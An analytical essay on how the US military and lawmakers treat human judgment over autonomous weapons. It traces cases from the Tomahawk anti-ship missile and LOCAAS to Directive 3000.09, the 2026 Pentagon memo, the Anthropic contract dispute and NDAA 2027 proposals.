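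Bryan McGrath, a retired Navy officer who trained on the Tomahawk anti-ship missile in the 1980s, called it "a weapon we just didn't want to fire" in an interview for Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*. (Scharre, a former Army sniper, led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons.) McGrath explained that the missile could fly farther than the ship's own sensors could detect, so a helicopter or patrol aircraft had to find the target. Unless the aircraft stayed to watch, nobody knew what other ships had sailed into the area by the time the missile arrived, and the missile could not reliably tell an enemy warship from a merchant ship. The risk to merchant ships might have been acceptable in an all-out war with the Soviet Navy, but in anything less, an officer was unlikely to get approval to shoot.

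McGrath also worried about wasting missiles, because he had few and any that found no target would be lost. "And I may have to fight tomorrow," he said.

The Navy retired the missile in 1994 without having used it in combat, and then relied on the Harpoon, which reaches only 67 nautical miles. McGrath's explanation is one officer's recollection, not a Navy record of the decision, but later events fit it. When Scharre asked what he would most want in a future missile, McGrath chose a data link, so that the crew could communicate with the missile in flight. Later land-attack Tomahawks got a satellite link that lets controllers redirect them in flight. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the Navy was preparing to put a new anti-ship Tomahawk on its destroyers by late September 2025.

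The best evidence that the Navy had no objection in principle to autonomous weapons is CAPTOR, a mine it had from 1979. CAPTOR was a torpedo in a capsule anchored to the deep ocean floor. It listened for hostile submarines, ignored surface ships, and released its torpedo without a person deciding to fire. Work considers the risk of a mistake to have been extremely low, because there was nothing civilian at that depth and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were. The anti-ship Tomahawk was no more autonomous than CAPTOR, but it had to search for its target in waters full of ships that were not the enemy's.

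### The munition that hunted launchers

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired ballistic missiles from mobile launchers and drove off before aircraft could find them. The Air Force and the Army later developed a small flying munition called LOCAAS to hunt such launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles, search a 62-square-mile area, and destroy anything that matched a library of approved targets. A person chose the area and the kinds of target, and the munition found and attacked individual targets on its own.

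The tests succeeded, but the services never fielded the weapon. Work writes that Pentagon leaders thought the risk of "unintended engagements" (attacks on people or things nobody meant to attack) was too high. They worried more when the weapon would search a larger area or for a longer time. A data link would have let a person check the target first, but it would have made the weapon more expensive and given the enemy something to jam.

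In *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026), an Army War College monograph, Brennan Deveraux puts more weight on money. He argues that autonomous weapons of the 1980s and 1990s cost too much for the benefit commanders expected, partly because commanders doubted the weapons would work. The two explanations are compatible, since leaders distrusted the weapon and the remedy, a data link, was hard to justify on a munition meant to be inexpensive.

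Work is not a neutral source. He cites LOCAAS as proof that the Pentagon will abandon a weapon it cannot trust, and he explains the leaders' worry by a rule that the Pentagon published only in 2012, two decades after the war that prompted the weapon. But his explanation fits what the services did accept. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American aircraft dropped canisters that each scattered 40 small warheads, called skeets, over a group of armored vehicles. Each skeet picked its own vehicle, but it had only a few seconds to search, and the aircrew had to know beforehand that there were tanks below. LOCAAS could search for far longer and over a far larger area, which gave it more chances to pick the wrong target.

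### Three robots behind sandbags

In June 2007 the Army sent three armed robots called SWORDS to Iraq. Each was a small tracked vehicle with a light machine gun. Danger Room's *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)* (2008) reported that the robots were still in Iraq, correcting within days the best-known story about them, that a gun had swung around by itself and the Army had pulled them out. The manufacturer, Foster-Miller, called the story "an urban legend" but admitted to three movements that nobody had commanded, all before the robot passed its safety certification in 2006. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint caused another. In the third case, a motor overheated on a steep slope and shut off, and the robot slid back down.

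Commanders in Iraq kept the robots behind sandbags as fixed guns. An executive at the company complained that they might as well have put the gun on a tripod. Magnuson's *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, a 2008 report for the magazine National Defense, quotes Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground combat systems. Fahey said the turret had moved without a command and that, although the gun had never fired by itself, "everybody lost confidence in it." The Army had developed the robot under an urgent request, without thorough engineering. Magnuson's *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots*, written years later, gives a slightly different account, in which the whole chassis moved during a demonstration for senior officers shortly before the robots shipped.

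Money was a problem too. The Army had approved 80 more robots, but a spokesman quoted in *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (2007) blamed "limited funding" for the delay. He said this months before Fahey spoke of lost confidence, so the shortage probably wasn't just a polite excuse. But the Army never went on to ask for the money, which suggests that it no longer wanted the robots very much. The two causes are hard to separate any further.

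A soldier aimed and fired every shot from SWORDS by remote control, and the machine could not choose a target itself. The officers feared that an armed machine might move without permission, which is the old problem of use control on a small scale.

Lisa Shay, an Army lieutenant colonel, did object to such robots on principle. In *Pandora's Box*, a Naval War College paper, Shay (2010) argued that commanders should not use armed ground robots in Iraq or Afghanistan even with a soldier at the controls. The operator sees less through a camera than with the naked eye, and in a city he has to stay within a few dozen yards of the robot, where the danger to himself distracts him. She also thought that sending an armed robot into somebody's home would lead local people to think Americans would rather risk civilian lives than their own. In her view, soldiers have the right to inflict harm partly because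 they accept that they may be harmed. But this principle is about sharing danger, so it would count against a remote-controlled gun as much as against an autonomous one.

Attitudes to remote-controlled guns have changed since, at least in Ukraine. A Ukrainian ground robot with a heavy machine gun held an intersection against Russian assaults for 45 days in the summer of 2025, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026). Drones overhead showed the remote operator where the enemy was, which made up for some of what the camera missed. An army defending a road junction also has less need to win over the people in front of it.

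### Keeping hold of the fight

Frank Kendall, who later became the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, served in an Army air defense unit during the Cold War. He told Scharre that its Hawk missiles had an automatic mode "that we never used," although he could imagine switching it on in an extreme situation. Air defenders have particular reason to be cautious because friendly aircraft share the sky with the enemy's. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down British and American aircraft in Iraq.

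Political leaders worry more that a mistake could start a war. Sinking a merchant ship during a standoff could do so, which would explain why approval for the anti-ship Tomahawk was hardest to get before a war had begun. A Brookings fellow quoted in Popular Science's *Straw Men Are Building Metal Men To Kill You* says that national security staff do "not want to give up control of the conflict." The same fellow suspects that the public forgives civilian deaths more easily when a person caused them. If so, an official who approves an autonomous weapon takes a bigger political risk than one who approves an ordinary weapon with the same error rate.

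Discipline depends on people as well. The US Army practices "mission command", in which a superior sets the goal and trusts subordinates to find the means. In a 2020 paper for an Army association, whose abstract appears in Small Wars Journal, Robert Bunker argues that this is meant only for people commanding people. A superior can rely on a lieutenant's sense of honor and can court-martial the lieutenant, but can do neither with a machine.

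Some of the reluctance was more about who gets to fight than about control. In 2006, at the height of a boom in defense spending, the Pentagon canceled a joint program for a stealthy combat drone. The Navy continued alone but gradually reduced its plans to a drone for refueling piloted jets, even though Congress was pressing for a combat drone and Chinese missiles could outrange the Navy's aircraft. Scharre, who worked at the Pentagon for much of this time, attributes this to "intense cultural resistance" to giving combat jobs to aircraft without pilots. Like SWORDS, these drones would not necessarily have chosen their own targets, so a service's wish to keep its pilots in combat is not the same as a considered view about who should decide to fire.

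### What soldiers notice and what they miss

In the spring of 2004, Scharre's sniper team was on a mountain near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan when a girl of five or six walked up from the village with two goats. She circled the team slowly, glancing at them often. They later realized that she had been reporting their position by radio, and Taliban fighters soon arrived. Scharre writes that the law would have let his team shoot her, because she was taking part in the fighting and the law sets no minimum age for that. A machine programmed to attack every lawful target would have killed her. When the team discussed afterward what to do differently next time, nobody raised the idea of shooting her.

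This is a good case for human judgment, but other soldiers in the same war made much worse decisions. In an analysis of combat there, misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and Work adds that human operators made most of those errors. CNA (2018), a report from a research organization that works for the American military, describes some of them. In one, girls cutting grass with sickles were mistaken for armed men. In another, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter.

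Ray Ramos once mistakenly authorized fire on fellow Rangers, and he still wants people to make that decision. In August 2009 he was leading an Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, in eastern Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorized them to fire. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recounts the panicked radio call that followed. His men had fired at the wrong place, wounding one Ranger with a bullet and another with a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

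Ramos accepts that software might have prevented the shooting by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. But he argues that they can't replace people in close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. He writes that a soldier weighs the whole scene, while a computer only compares its inputs with patterns it has learned. He doesn't think more data or computing power will change this.

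His own case supports part of this. It is a strong argument for giving commanders better decision-support systems, but a weaker one for human judgment, which failed under conditions about as good as a ground commander gets. A machine fed the same reports might well have fired too. But armies also value knowing who made the decision, and after the shooting everyone knew within minutes, because he said so.

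Armies also can't assume that their soldiers' judgment will be humane. Shay cites an anonymous survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq in 2006. Only about 40 percent agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and about 10 percent admitted to mistreating them or damaging their property. Fifty-five percent of the soldiers and 40 percent of the Marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing a noncombatant. Surveys of 2,279 soldiers in Iraq and 699 in Afghanistan in 2007 had similar results on conduct and reporting. Shay concluded that it would be premature to give such troops a weapon that put more distance between them and the people they shot. Someone else could use the same results to argue for letting a machine decide, because it doesn't get angry. The surveys covered how troops treat civilians in general, not how well they choose targets,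 so they don't show which argument is right.

### Deveraux's four pillars

Deveraux would address many of these worries with rules for the people who use autonomous weapons. He thinks the debate focuses too much on the last seconds of an attack, and that the important human decisions come earlier. His January 2026 monograph proposes four "pillars": certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

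Suppose a division wants to send drones deep into enemy territory to hunt for rocket launchers. Certification means that the officers who plan the mission and the operators who launch the drones have trained on that weapon and passed realistic tests. Deveraux wants one organization, such as the Army's artillery or aviation school, to run the training. Authority is the power to approve the launch. He suggests giving it to a division or a joint task force for a controversial weapon that flies this deep, and to brigades or even battalions for less controversial weapons. He warns against reserving the decision for the defense secretary, because the weapon would then rarely be used.

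Restrictions come partly from the Pentagon, which might forbid attacks on people or on trucks that look like civilian ones, and partly from a checklist for each mission. The division's staff would have to set the flight paths, the search areas and how long the drones may go without human contact, and explain why they needed an autonomous weapon. Finally, accountability means investigating any unintended attack and recording it in a shared database, as the services do with aviation accidents, though the commander would not necessarily be fired.

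Deveraux thinks that if a commander has done all this, the launch already reflects appropriate human judgment and nobody needs to approve each strike. He goes further and says that people are always in control of these weapons, because they design them, give them missions and decide where to use them. Scharre had already objected to that reasoning, pointing out that there is a person somewhere behind every weapon, so what matters is how much freedom the weapon has once someone activates it.

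The restrictions and the checklist do limit that freedom. The certification helps less, because it applies to people. A well-trained operator can know how a target recognizer is supposed to work and still not know when it will fail. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, calls for certifying the weapon itself before the Pentagon awards a contract, to establish where it can be trusted and when it is likely to fail. Pentagon leaders in effect asked the same questions about LOCAAS and were unhappy with the answers.

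### If machines became more reliable than soldiers

The objection about cost is already disappearing, for reasons that have little to do with reliability. Deveraux says that AI and mass-produced small drones have reversed the old balance of cost and benefit. McGrath could not afford to waste a missile on an empty patch of sea, but a drone that finds no target can fly home, and if it is cheap enough, losing it matters little.

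Better machines would most directly weaken the fear of hitting friendly troops or civilians. Work expects AI to reduce misidentification, citing the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. He blames the shootdown on the overload its commanders faced and thinks better automation might have prevented it.

A commander needs to know when a weapon is likely to be wrong, as well as how accurate it is on average. Anthony Pfaff, who directs the institute that published Deveraux's monograph, argues in it that being able to explain a targeting system probably matters more than its accuracy, because the explanation lets a commander judge the risk and adjust. A flaw in a target recognizer is also present in every weapon that carries it, whereas an exhausted platoon's misreading of a ridgeline is a single error. Testing is supposed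 to find such flaws, but a manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told Scharre he feared that autonomy would advance faster than the ability to test it.

Making a weapon more reliable helps even less with political control. A perfectly reliable weapon still carries out the orders it had at launch, and a ceasefire may have begun since. Leaders worried about escalation need a way to recall the weapon, which is why McGrath wanted the data link. This is a lasting reason to keep a person in contact with the weapon, at least until an enemy jams the link, but that person doesn't have to approve each shot.

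The argument from legal liability could even come to favor machines. If a machine had clearly killed fewer civilians than human gunners in realistic conditions, an officer who insisted on human gunners might have to explain the extra deaths under the duty of precaution. Kendall, who had no answer yet, told Scharre that once machines are better than people, "we'll have a tough decision to make."

The case of the girl with the goats is harder to plan for. An army's rules of engagement could forbid its machines to attack children, which would protect the next such girl if the machine recognized her as a child. But the rule would not cover other unusual cases that nobody foresaw, and a test can measure reliability only in situations that somebody thought to include. Ramos claims that no amount of computing will ever close this gap. His own experience can't support so strong a claim, but armies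 have good reason to wait for evidence before assuming he is wrong.

Some forces appear to have let machines choose targets already. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that in about 2024, ten autonomous drones attacked a field near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and killed at least two soldiers. It was a Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who said that AI identified the targets, which may be why experts told Al-Monitor in August 2026 that they knew of no confirmed case. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area. The result was predictable in a sense, but only because the people launching the drones were willing to kill everyone there, so the drones didn't need better judgment than a soldier's.

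## The view that commanders must keep judgment but need not approve every shot

The US government holds that commanders must exercise judgment over the use of force, but can do much of this beforehand, when they choose the weapon, the area and the kinds of target. This policy would not have ruled out the attack near Bakhmut just because nobody approved each strike. How much judgment commanders need depends on the weapon and the mission. Critics object that such a flexible rule may require very little of them.

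Both versions of Pentagon Directive 3000.09 require the services to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people in charge of them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The first version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), dates from November 2012. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the revised version, the department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), in January 2023. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, called the revision the first major update since 2012, while a Pentagon official quoted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) called it "a clarification, not a major change." The official was right about the central sentence on human judgment, which has barely changed.

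### Which weapons the directive covers

The directive classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator selects the target, either an individual target or a "specific target group," and as autonomous if the weapon can select the target itself. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. Drones that hunt for any tank of a certain model are therefore autonomous, even if a person carefully wrote the target list.

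Missiles that find their target only after launch are harder to classify because their category can depend on how the crew uses them. They count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker, when it switches on, will detect only what the operator chose. The anti-ship Tomahawk of the 1980s would probably have failed this test because, by McGrath's account, nobody knew which ships would be in the area when it arrived. The same missile might have passed if fired at a lone warship close by.

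Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", the directive's term for having a human on the loop. Its definition of an autonomous weapon includes these but "is not limited to" them, so it can also cover weapons that nobody supervises.

The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines, or munitions that an operator steers all the way by wire or laser. It presumably does not cover CAPTOR, the Navy's submarine-hunting mine. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it seems not to cover software such as Maven, which proposes targets for people to approve, unless the software forms part of a weapon. If so, the best-known American rule on machines and killing had little bearing on how AI helped to pick targets in Iran.

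It also doesn't bind the rest of the government. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that it doesn't cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or the police and border agencies.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive does not require a human in the loop to approve each target or shot. It also doesn't require a human on the loop for every weapon, because the Pentagon may approve an autonomous weapon that runs unsupervised.

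Its requirements mostly concern design and preparation. The weapon must *allow* people to exercise judgment. Its controls must clearly show trained operators what the machine will do and what they must do, and give them a clear way to switch its functions on and off. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, and if it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator. The services must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgment. Anyone who authorizes or operates the weapon must then use it "with appropriate care" and obey the law of war and the rules of engagement.

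The Pentagon has never defined "appropriate" in the directive, and the Arms Control Association noted that the 2023 revision again left the phrase unexplained. Descriptions of the policy sometimes include requirements that are not in its text. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an analysis by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani for the Lieber Institute, a West Point center that studies the law of war, says commanders and operators must be able to understand, intervene in and override a weapon's functions "when necessary." The closest requirement in the directive is one of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which says engineers must build in the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior. The principle does not require a person to be watching, and a munition that disables itself might satisfy it.

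### Two reviews, with exemptions

Suppose the Army wants to buy the drones in Deveraux's example, which fly deep into enemy territory and hunt for rocket launchers. Nobody will pick the individual launchers, so the drones are autonomous and senior officials must approve them twice.

The first approval comes before formal development. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. They check that the design allows for human judgment when the drones are used as the Army plans, that the drones will stay within their intended time and area, and that the plan accounts for the risk to people and things that are not targets. They also need a testing plan and a preliminary legal review.

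The second approval comes before the Army puts the drones into operational use, and the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The Army must now demonstrate what it had earlier only planned. It needs test results, trained operators, a finished legal review, and a way to notice when field conditions no longer match those of the tests. Calling the drones prototypes would not avoid the review, because the directive counts prototypes in operational use as fielded weapons. If the Army later changes the algorithm or the target list so much that the drones no longer resemble what the officials approved, it needs both approvals again.

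Many weapons skip these reviews. The directive's categories would seem to sort some familiar cases as follows:

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on a tank the crew selected | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| A ship's guns in automatic mode against incoming missiles, with a sailor able to stop them | No | Supervised weapons may defend crewed ships and bases against fast or massed attacks |
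| The same guns with nobody able to intervene | Yes | The exemption applies only to supervised weapons |
| An automatic gun that defends a base against people on foot | Yes | The exemption covers attacks on equipment, not on people |
| A supervised automatic gun that protects an uncrewed ship from drones | No | The 2023 text also exempts the defense of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| A jammer that disables drones by itself | No | It uses no lethal or physical force |
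| Drones that hunt for rocket launchers | Yes | No exemption applies |

An exemption removes only the senior review. The gun on the ship still has to pass its tests and a legal review, and its design must allow appropriate human judgment.

The row about people on foot shows how American policy differs from the ICRC's proposal, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people. Under American policy, three senior Pentagon officials would review such a weapon and could approve it.

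The deputy defense secretary can waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need," but not the rules on design and testing. So even a weapon the Army rushes into a war is supposed to have gone through realistic tests.

### The testing rules

Those tests must show that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts and tries to fool it. Testers must also look for unplanned behavior. If the weapon uses AI, they must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data to correct faults found in the field. When engineers change the software after the first operational tests, testers must check that every important safety feature still works.

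This partly addresses Pfaff's worry that a commander needs to know when a weapon is likely to be wrong. But the directive gives no maximum error rate. It defines failure broadly enough to include human error, decoys and jamming, and requires the services to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. Under the directive, minimizing failure "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets." That is reasonable, since a weapon that never fires is useless, but the directive leaves officials to decide what is acceptable. It does have the research under secretary oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so the Pentagon evidently thinks that thresholds of some kind are possible.

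### The case Americans make in Geneva

American delegates defend this approach at the UN talks in Geneva held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Mako and Al-Thani, writing for the Lieber Institute, find the same three arguments in every American statement there.

One US objection to a treaty is that existing law already requires human judgment where it is most needed, in distinction, proportionality and precaution. The ICRC agrees but still wants a treaty. If the United States thinks the law already requires this judgment, it should lose little by agreeing to a treaty that says so. Its objection is stronger against limits that go beyond current law, such as the ICRC's proposal to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians altogether.

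Delegates also argue that fixed standards would hold back American forces against enemies who observe none, but some standards would restrict them more than others. A rule that somebody must approve every shot could be fatal for a ship under missile attack, while a limit on how long a drone may search would be much less restrictive. Mako and Al-Thani worry that "meaningful human control" could force operators to stay in manual mode constantly, but neither the ICRC nor Human Rights Watch asks for that, so the two sides are closer on this point than their slogans suggest.

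The remaining argument is that people stay accountable throughout a weapon's life. Lawyers review it before it reaches the field, commanders set the limits of the mission, and operators watch and intervene when they have to. The directive supports this fairly well, since it gives a named office responsibility for each stage from design to use. It doesn't settle who is to blame if everyone did their job and the weapon still killed the wrong people.

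In March 2026 more than 70 states backed a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control." The second phrase included the American word, "judgment," and allowed for context. The American delegation still rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

Judgment and care describe how a person decides, while control also describes whether the weapon then does what that person intended. A commander can study the target area, choose a well-tested drone and launch it in good faith, but have no influence over it an hour later. That launch would satisfy the American phrase but might not meet a standard of control. "Good faith" also protects honest mistakes, which fits how lawyers usually judge commanders, by what they knew at the time. It is less helpful to an official deciding whether to buy a weapon, because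 nobody can test a machine for good faith.

### Whether "appropriate" has a floor

The most common criticism of the American standard is that "appropriate" could mean almost anything. Human Rights Watch (2023) wrote that the revised directive missed an opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the original. If the standard sets no minimum level of judgment, an official can approve a weapon and describe whatever judgment is left as "appropriate."

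American delegates reply that no single threshold can fit every weapon. A system that shoots down drones over a base under attack may need less moment-to-moment human input than a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target) flying over a crowded city. The right amount can also differ between functions of the same weapon. Steering around a hill needs no human approval, but picking a target might.

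This is a good argument against applying the same rule to every weapon, but each kind of weapon could still have its own minimum level of human control. A government could require a person to approve each target in a city, require supervision of defensive guns, and set a time limit for weapons that search the open sea. Mako and Al-Thani, who think the American model offers real flexibility, recommend something like this. They want minimum review procedures and graded requirements for control over the riskiest functions, and warn that without such safeguards the standard could become "more formal than substantive."

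The directive sets some limits even while the meaning of "appropriate" is unsettled. A weapon fails its requirements if it hasn't had realistic tests or if it goes outside its intended area, and the law of war forbids some attacks however carefully a commander considered them. The weakness is that many of the limits depend on what the commander wants. A drone must stay within the time and area that its users intend, but the directive doesn't cap either, so a commander could have it search a whole province for a week and still meet this requirement.

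Mako and Al-Thani also cite the war in Gaza, where Israeli officers reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each target proposed by software before approving it. They take this as a warning that flexible standards can weaken under pressure. But those officers did approve each target, so the example is at least as much evidence that approval doesn't guarantee judgment. It supports requiring a minimum quality of judgment, which neither an approval requirement nor the word "appropriate" sets.

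### What the January 2026 memo changed

Any minimum the directive sets is Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change. Some critics thought it had done so on January 9, 2026, when Hegseth sent senior leaders a memo with a new AI strategy. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment.

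The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, did not cancel any existing weapons policy in the public part of its strategy, which mentions neither Directive 3000.09 nor human judgment. The strategy also has a classified annex on special initiatives, so the public text can't show whether existing policy still applies to every program.

Later events confirm that the directive was still in force. American delegates relied on its standard in Geneva that March. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Trump signed a national security memorandum on June 5 ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. That order would have been unnecessary if the January memo had already made the directive ineffective.

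Human Rights Watch still had grounds for concern, because three of Hegseth's orders could weaken the directive without mentioning it. The most important creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not in a statute, and the directive is not a statute. Hegseth also lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that the department must clear away. Read literally, the memo lets the board waive the directive's testing rules, which even the deputy secretary's emergency waiver doesn't cover. It is unclear whether Hegseth intended the board to have that power.

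He also told the chief digital and AI officer to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. The directive relies on some of that guidance, including the Pentagon's strategy for responsible AI, so what it requires in practice could change while its wording stays the same. (Defense One (2026) went further and counted "responsible AI" itself among the blockers. In the memo, responsible AI has a separate passage, which mostly concerns ideological "tuning" and suppliers' limits on use.)

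In the third order, Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Thirty days may be enough for software that drafts reports. But if the model helps a weapon choose targets, the directive requires new tests after the change, and realistic tests against an enemy who adapts are hard to finish in a month.

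According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the president's June memorandum pushes for faster adoption, but also for systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable" and preserve clear accountability. "Controllable" is close to the word that American delegates had refused three months earlier, although a press summary commits the government to little. The Pentagon's deadline for rewriting the directive was early September 2026.

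### "Any lawful use"

Hegseth's January memo also set off a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications," and gave officials 180 days to add the words "any lawful use" to every contract for AI services.

Liang reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. According to Human Rights Watch, the weapons the company ruled out were those that would select and engage targets with no human involvement.

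On February 27 Hegseth ordered officials to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk," a label that can cause a company to lose its defense business. He quickly signed a deal with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. Human Rights Watch says OpenAI agreed to "any lawful use," and the Lieber Institute says the agreement also referred to existing policy requirements for human control.

Anthropic's limit was stricter than American policy. The directive lets the Pentagon build a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human supervision if the right officials approve it. Anthropic would not supply its models for such a weapon even after a review. So the dispute was partly about autonomous weapons and partly about whether a supplier may add its own conditions to those set by the law and the Pentagon.

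The Pentagon has a reasonable case on that second question. Voters can remove a government but not the managers of an AI company, and a commander needs to know before a battle whether a supplier will object to how the forces use its product. But the maker of a model often knows best where it fails. If the maker thinks the model can't safely choose targets, its refusal to sell the model for that purpose is a warning that a reviewer applying the directive should want to hear.

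OpenAI's reference to existing policy may protect less than it seems to, because that policy doesn't require anyone to approve a shot. If the contract follows the policy as it changes, a new directive could also weaken the protection without OpenAI's agreement.

In June, Trump's memorandum turned the demand on Anthropic into a general rule. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), the memorandum orders agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A company in Anthropic's position must now drop its limits or expect to lose the work, leaving only the limits in the law and the government's own policies.

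### What Congress might put into law

Congress could make those limits firmer. The Barrier Removal Board can't waive a statute, and a use that violates one is not a "lawful use." If Congress put the directive's standard into law, the Pentagon could no longer drop it by memo, and companies' existing contracts would become safer without being amended.

The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do this in its version of the defense policy bill for 2027, which it approved on June 10 by 18 votes to 9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The text mostly follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and Liang reports that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It would turn the directive's review process into law, and it keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" as the standard. But it also specifies what a weapon needs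 in order to meet it:

- **Supervision.** Human operators must be able to supervise the weapon, and it must send them enough data to do so.
- **Termination.** Operators must have a way to intervene or end the attack, with a fail-safe that lets them take manual control.
- **Records.** The weapon must keep a record of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

A central repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. (The bill would also prohibit using autonomous systems or AI to decide on a nuclear launch.)

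These requirements would set something like a minimum standard for what counts as "appropriate," though they still don't put a human in the loop. A drone that nobody can contact after launch could pass the directive's review today but might not meet the Senate's rule on termination, depending on how strictly officials read it. The records would be most useful after something went wrong, when investigators could see what the machine had detected and why it chose its target. The repository would serve much of the purpose of the shared accident database that Deveraux wanted.

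Parts of the text came from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, describe his aim as keeping authority over lethal force with people. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, Liang notes. It gave the job of checking that weapons work in realistic conditions to the Pentagon's operational testing office. The administration had proposed to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, which could leave too few testers to do the thorough tests the rule requires.

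The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon. It required the department to update its own directive and consider many of the same issues, but gave fewer specifics. On July 14 the Senate failed to open debate on its bill by a vote of 50 to 46 (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026), short of the 60 votes needed. The negotiators therefore worked from the Senate committee's text and the version the House passed on July 22.

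The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the result on December 8, in an announcement that doesn't mention autonomous weapons. The first two titles of the negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), cover procurement and research. Their headings include autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships and standards for autonomous defenses against small drones, but none resembles the Senate's framework. This is only weak evidence that the negotiators dropped it, because recent defense acts have put many of their AI rules in later titles. If they did drop it, the American standard for human judgment remains a policy the Pentagon can rewrite, and "any lawful use" includes anything that only the policy forbids.

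## The view that some weapons should fire without waiting for a person

American policy permits weapons that fire without anyone's approval. Some people go further and argue that armed forces ought to prefer such weapons for certain jobs, because waiting for a person gets people killed. A missile can arrive before a crew has time to react. Jamming can cut a drone off from the pilot who would approve its attack, and Ukraine is short of pilots. The roboticist Ronald Arkin also argues that a machine might kill fewer civilians than a soldier would, because it feels neither fear nor anger. Only Arkin's argument depends on the machine having good judgment, since the others apply whenever a person's decision would come too late or not at all.

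### How long a ship has

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a ship's radar can't detect a missile flying just above the sea until it comes over the horizon. The missile's distance at that point, in kilometers, is about 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the antenna's height and the missile's height in meters. An antenna 20 meters up can detect a missile flying at 5 meters from 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 kilometers. If the missile flies at 300 meters per second, a little below the speed of sound, it hits the ship 92 seconds later. At 900 meters per second, it takes 31 seconds.

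The ship has to fire well before then. Suppose its interceptor averages 900 meters per second and the crew want to destroy the missile at least 5 kilometers away. The interceptor and the faster missile would meet halfway, so the ship must launch while the missile is still 10 kilometers out. Against the slower one it can wait until 6.7 kilometers. Suppose also that the radar and computers need 10 seconds to detect the missile and establish its track. These are round numbers, but they show roughly what is left for people to identify the missile and decide:

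| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From horizon to impact | 92 seconds | 31 seconds |
| From horizon to the last useful launch | 70 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Left for people after detection and tracking | 60 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Left for people if they want time for a second shot | 46 seconds | None |

The last row assumes that the crew need 5 seconds to see whether the first interceptor hit. To have time for a second shot at the faster missile, they would have to launch the first interceptor when the missile was 29 kilometers away and still below the horizon.

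A trained officer can probably judge one track in 60 seconds. If ten missiles arrive together, the officer has six seconds for each slow one and one second for each fast one. Approving all ten at once would be quicker, but it would be much the same as switching on an automatic mode.

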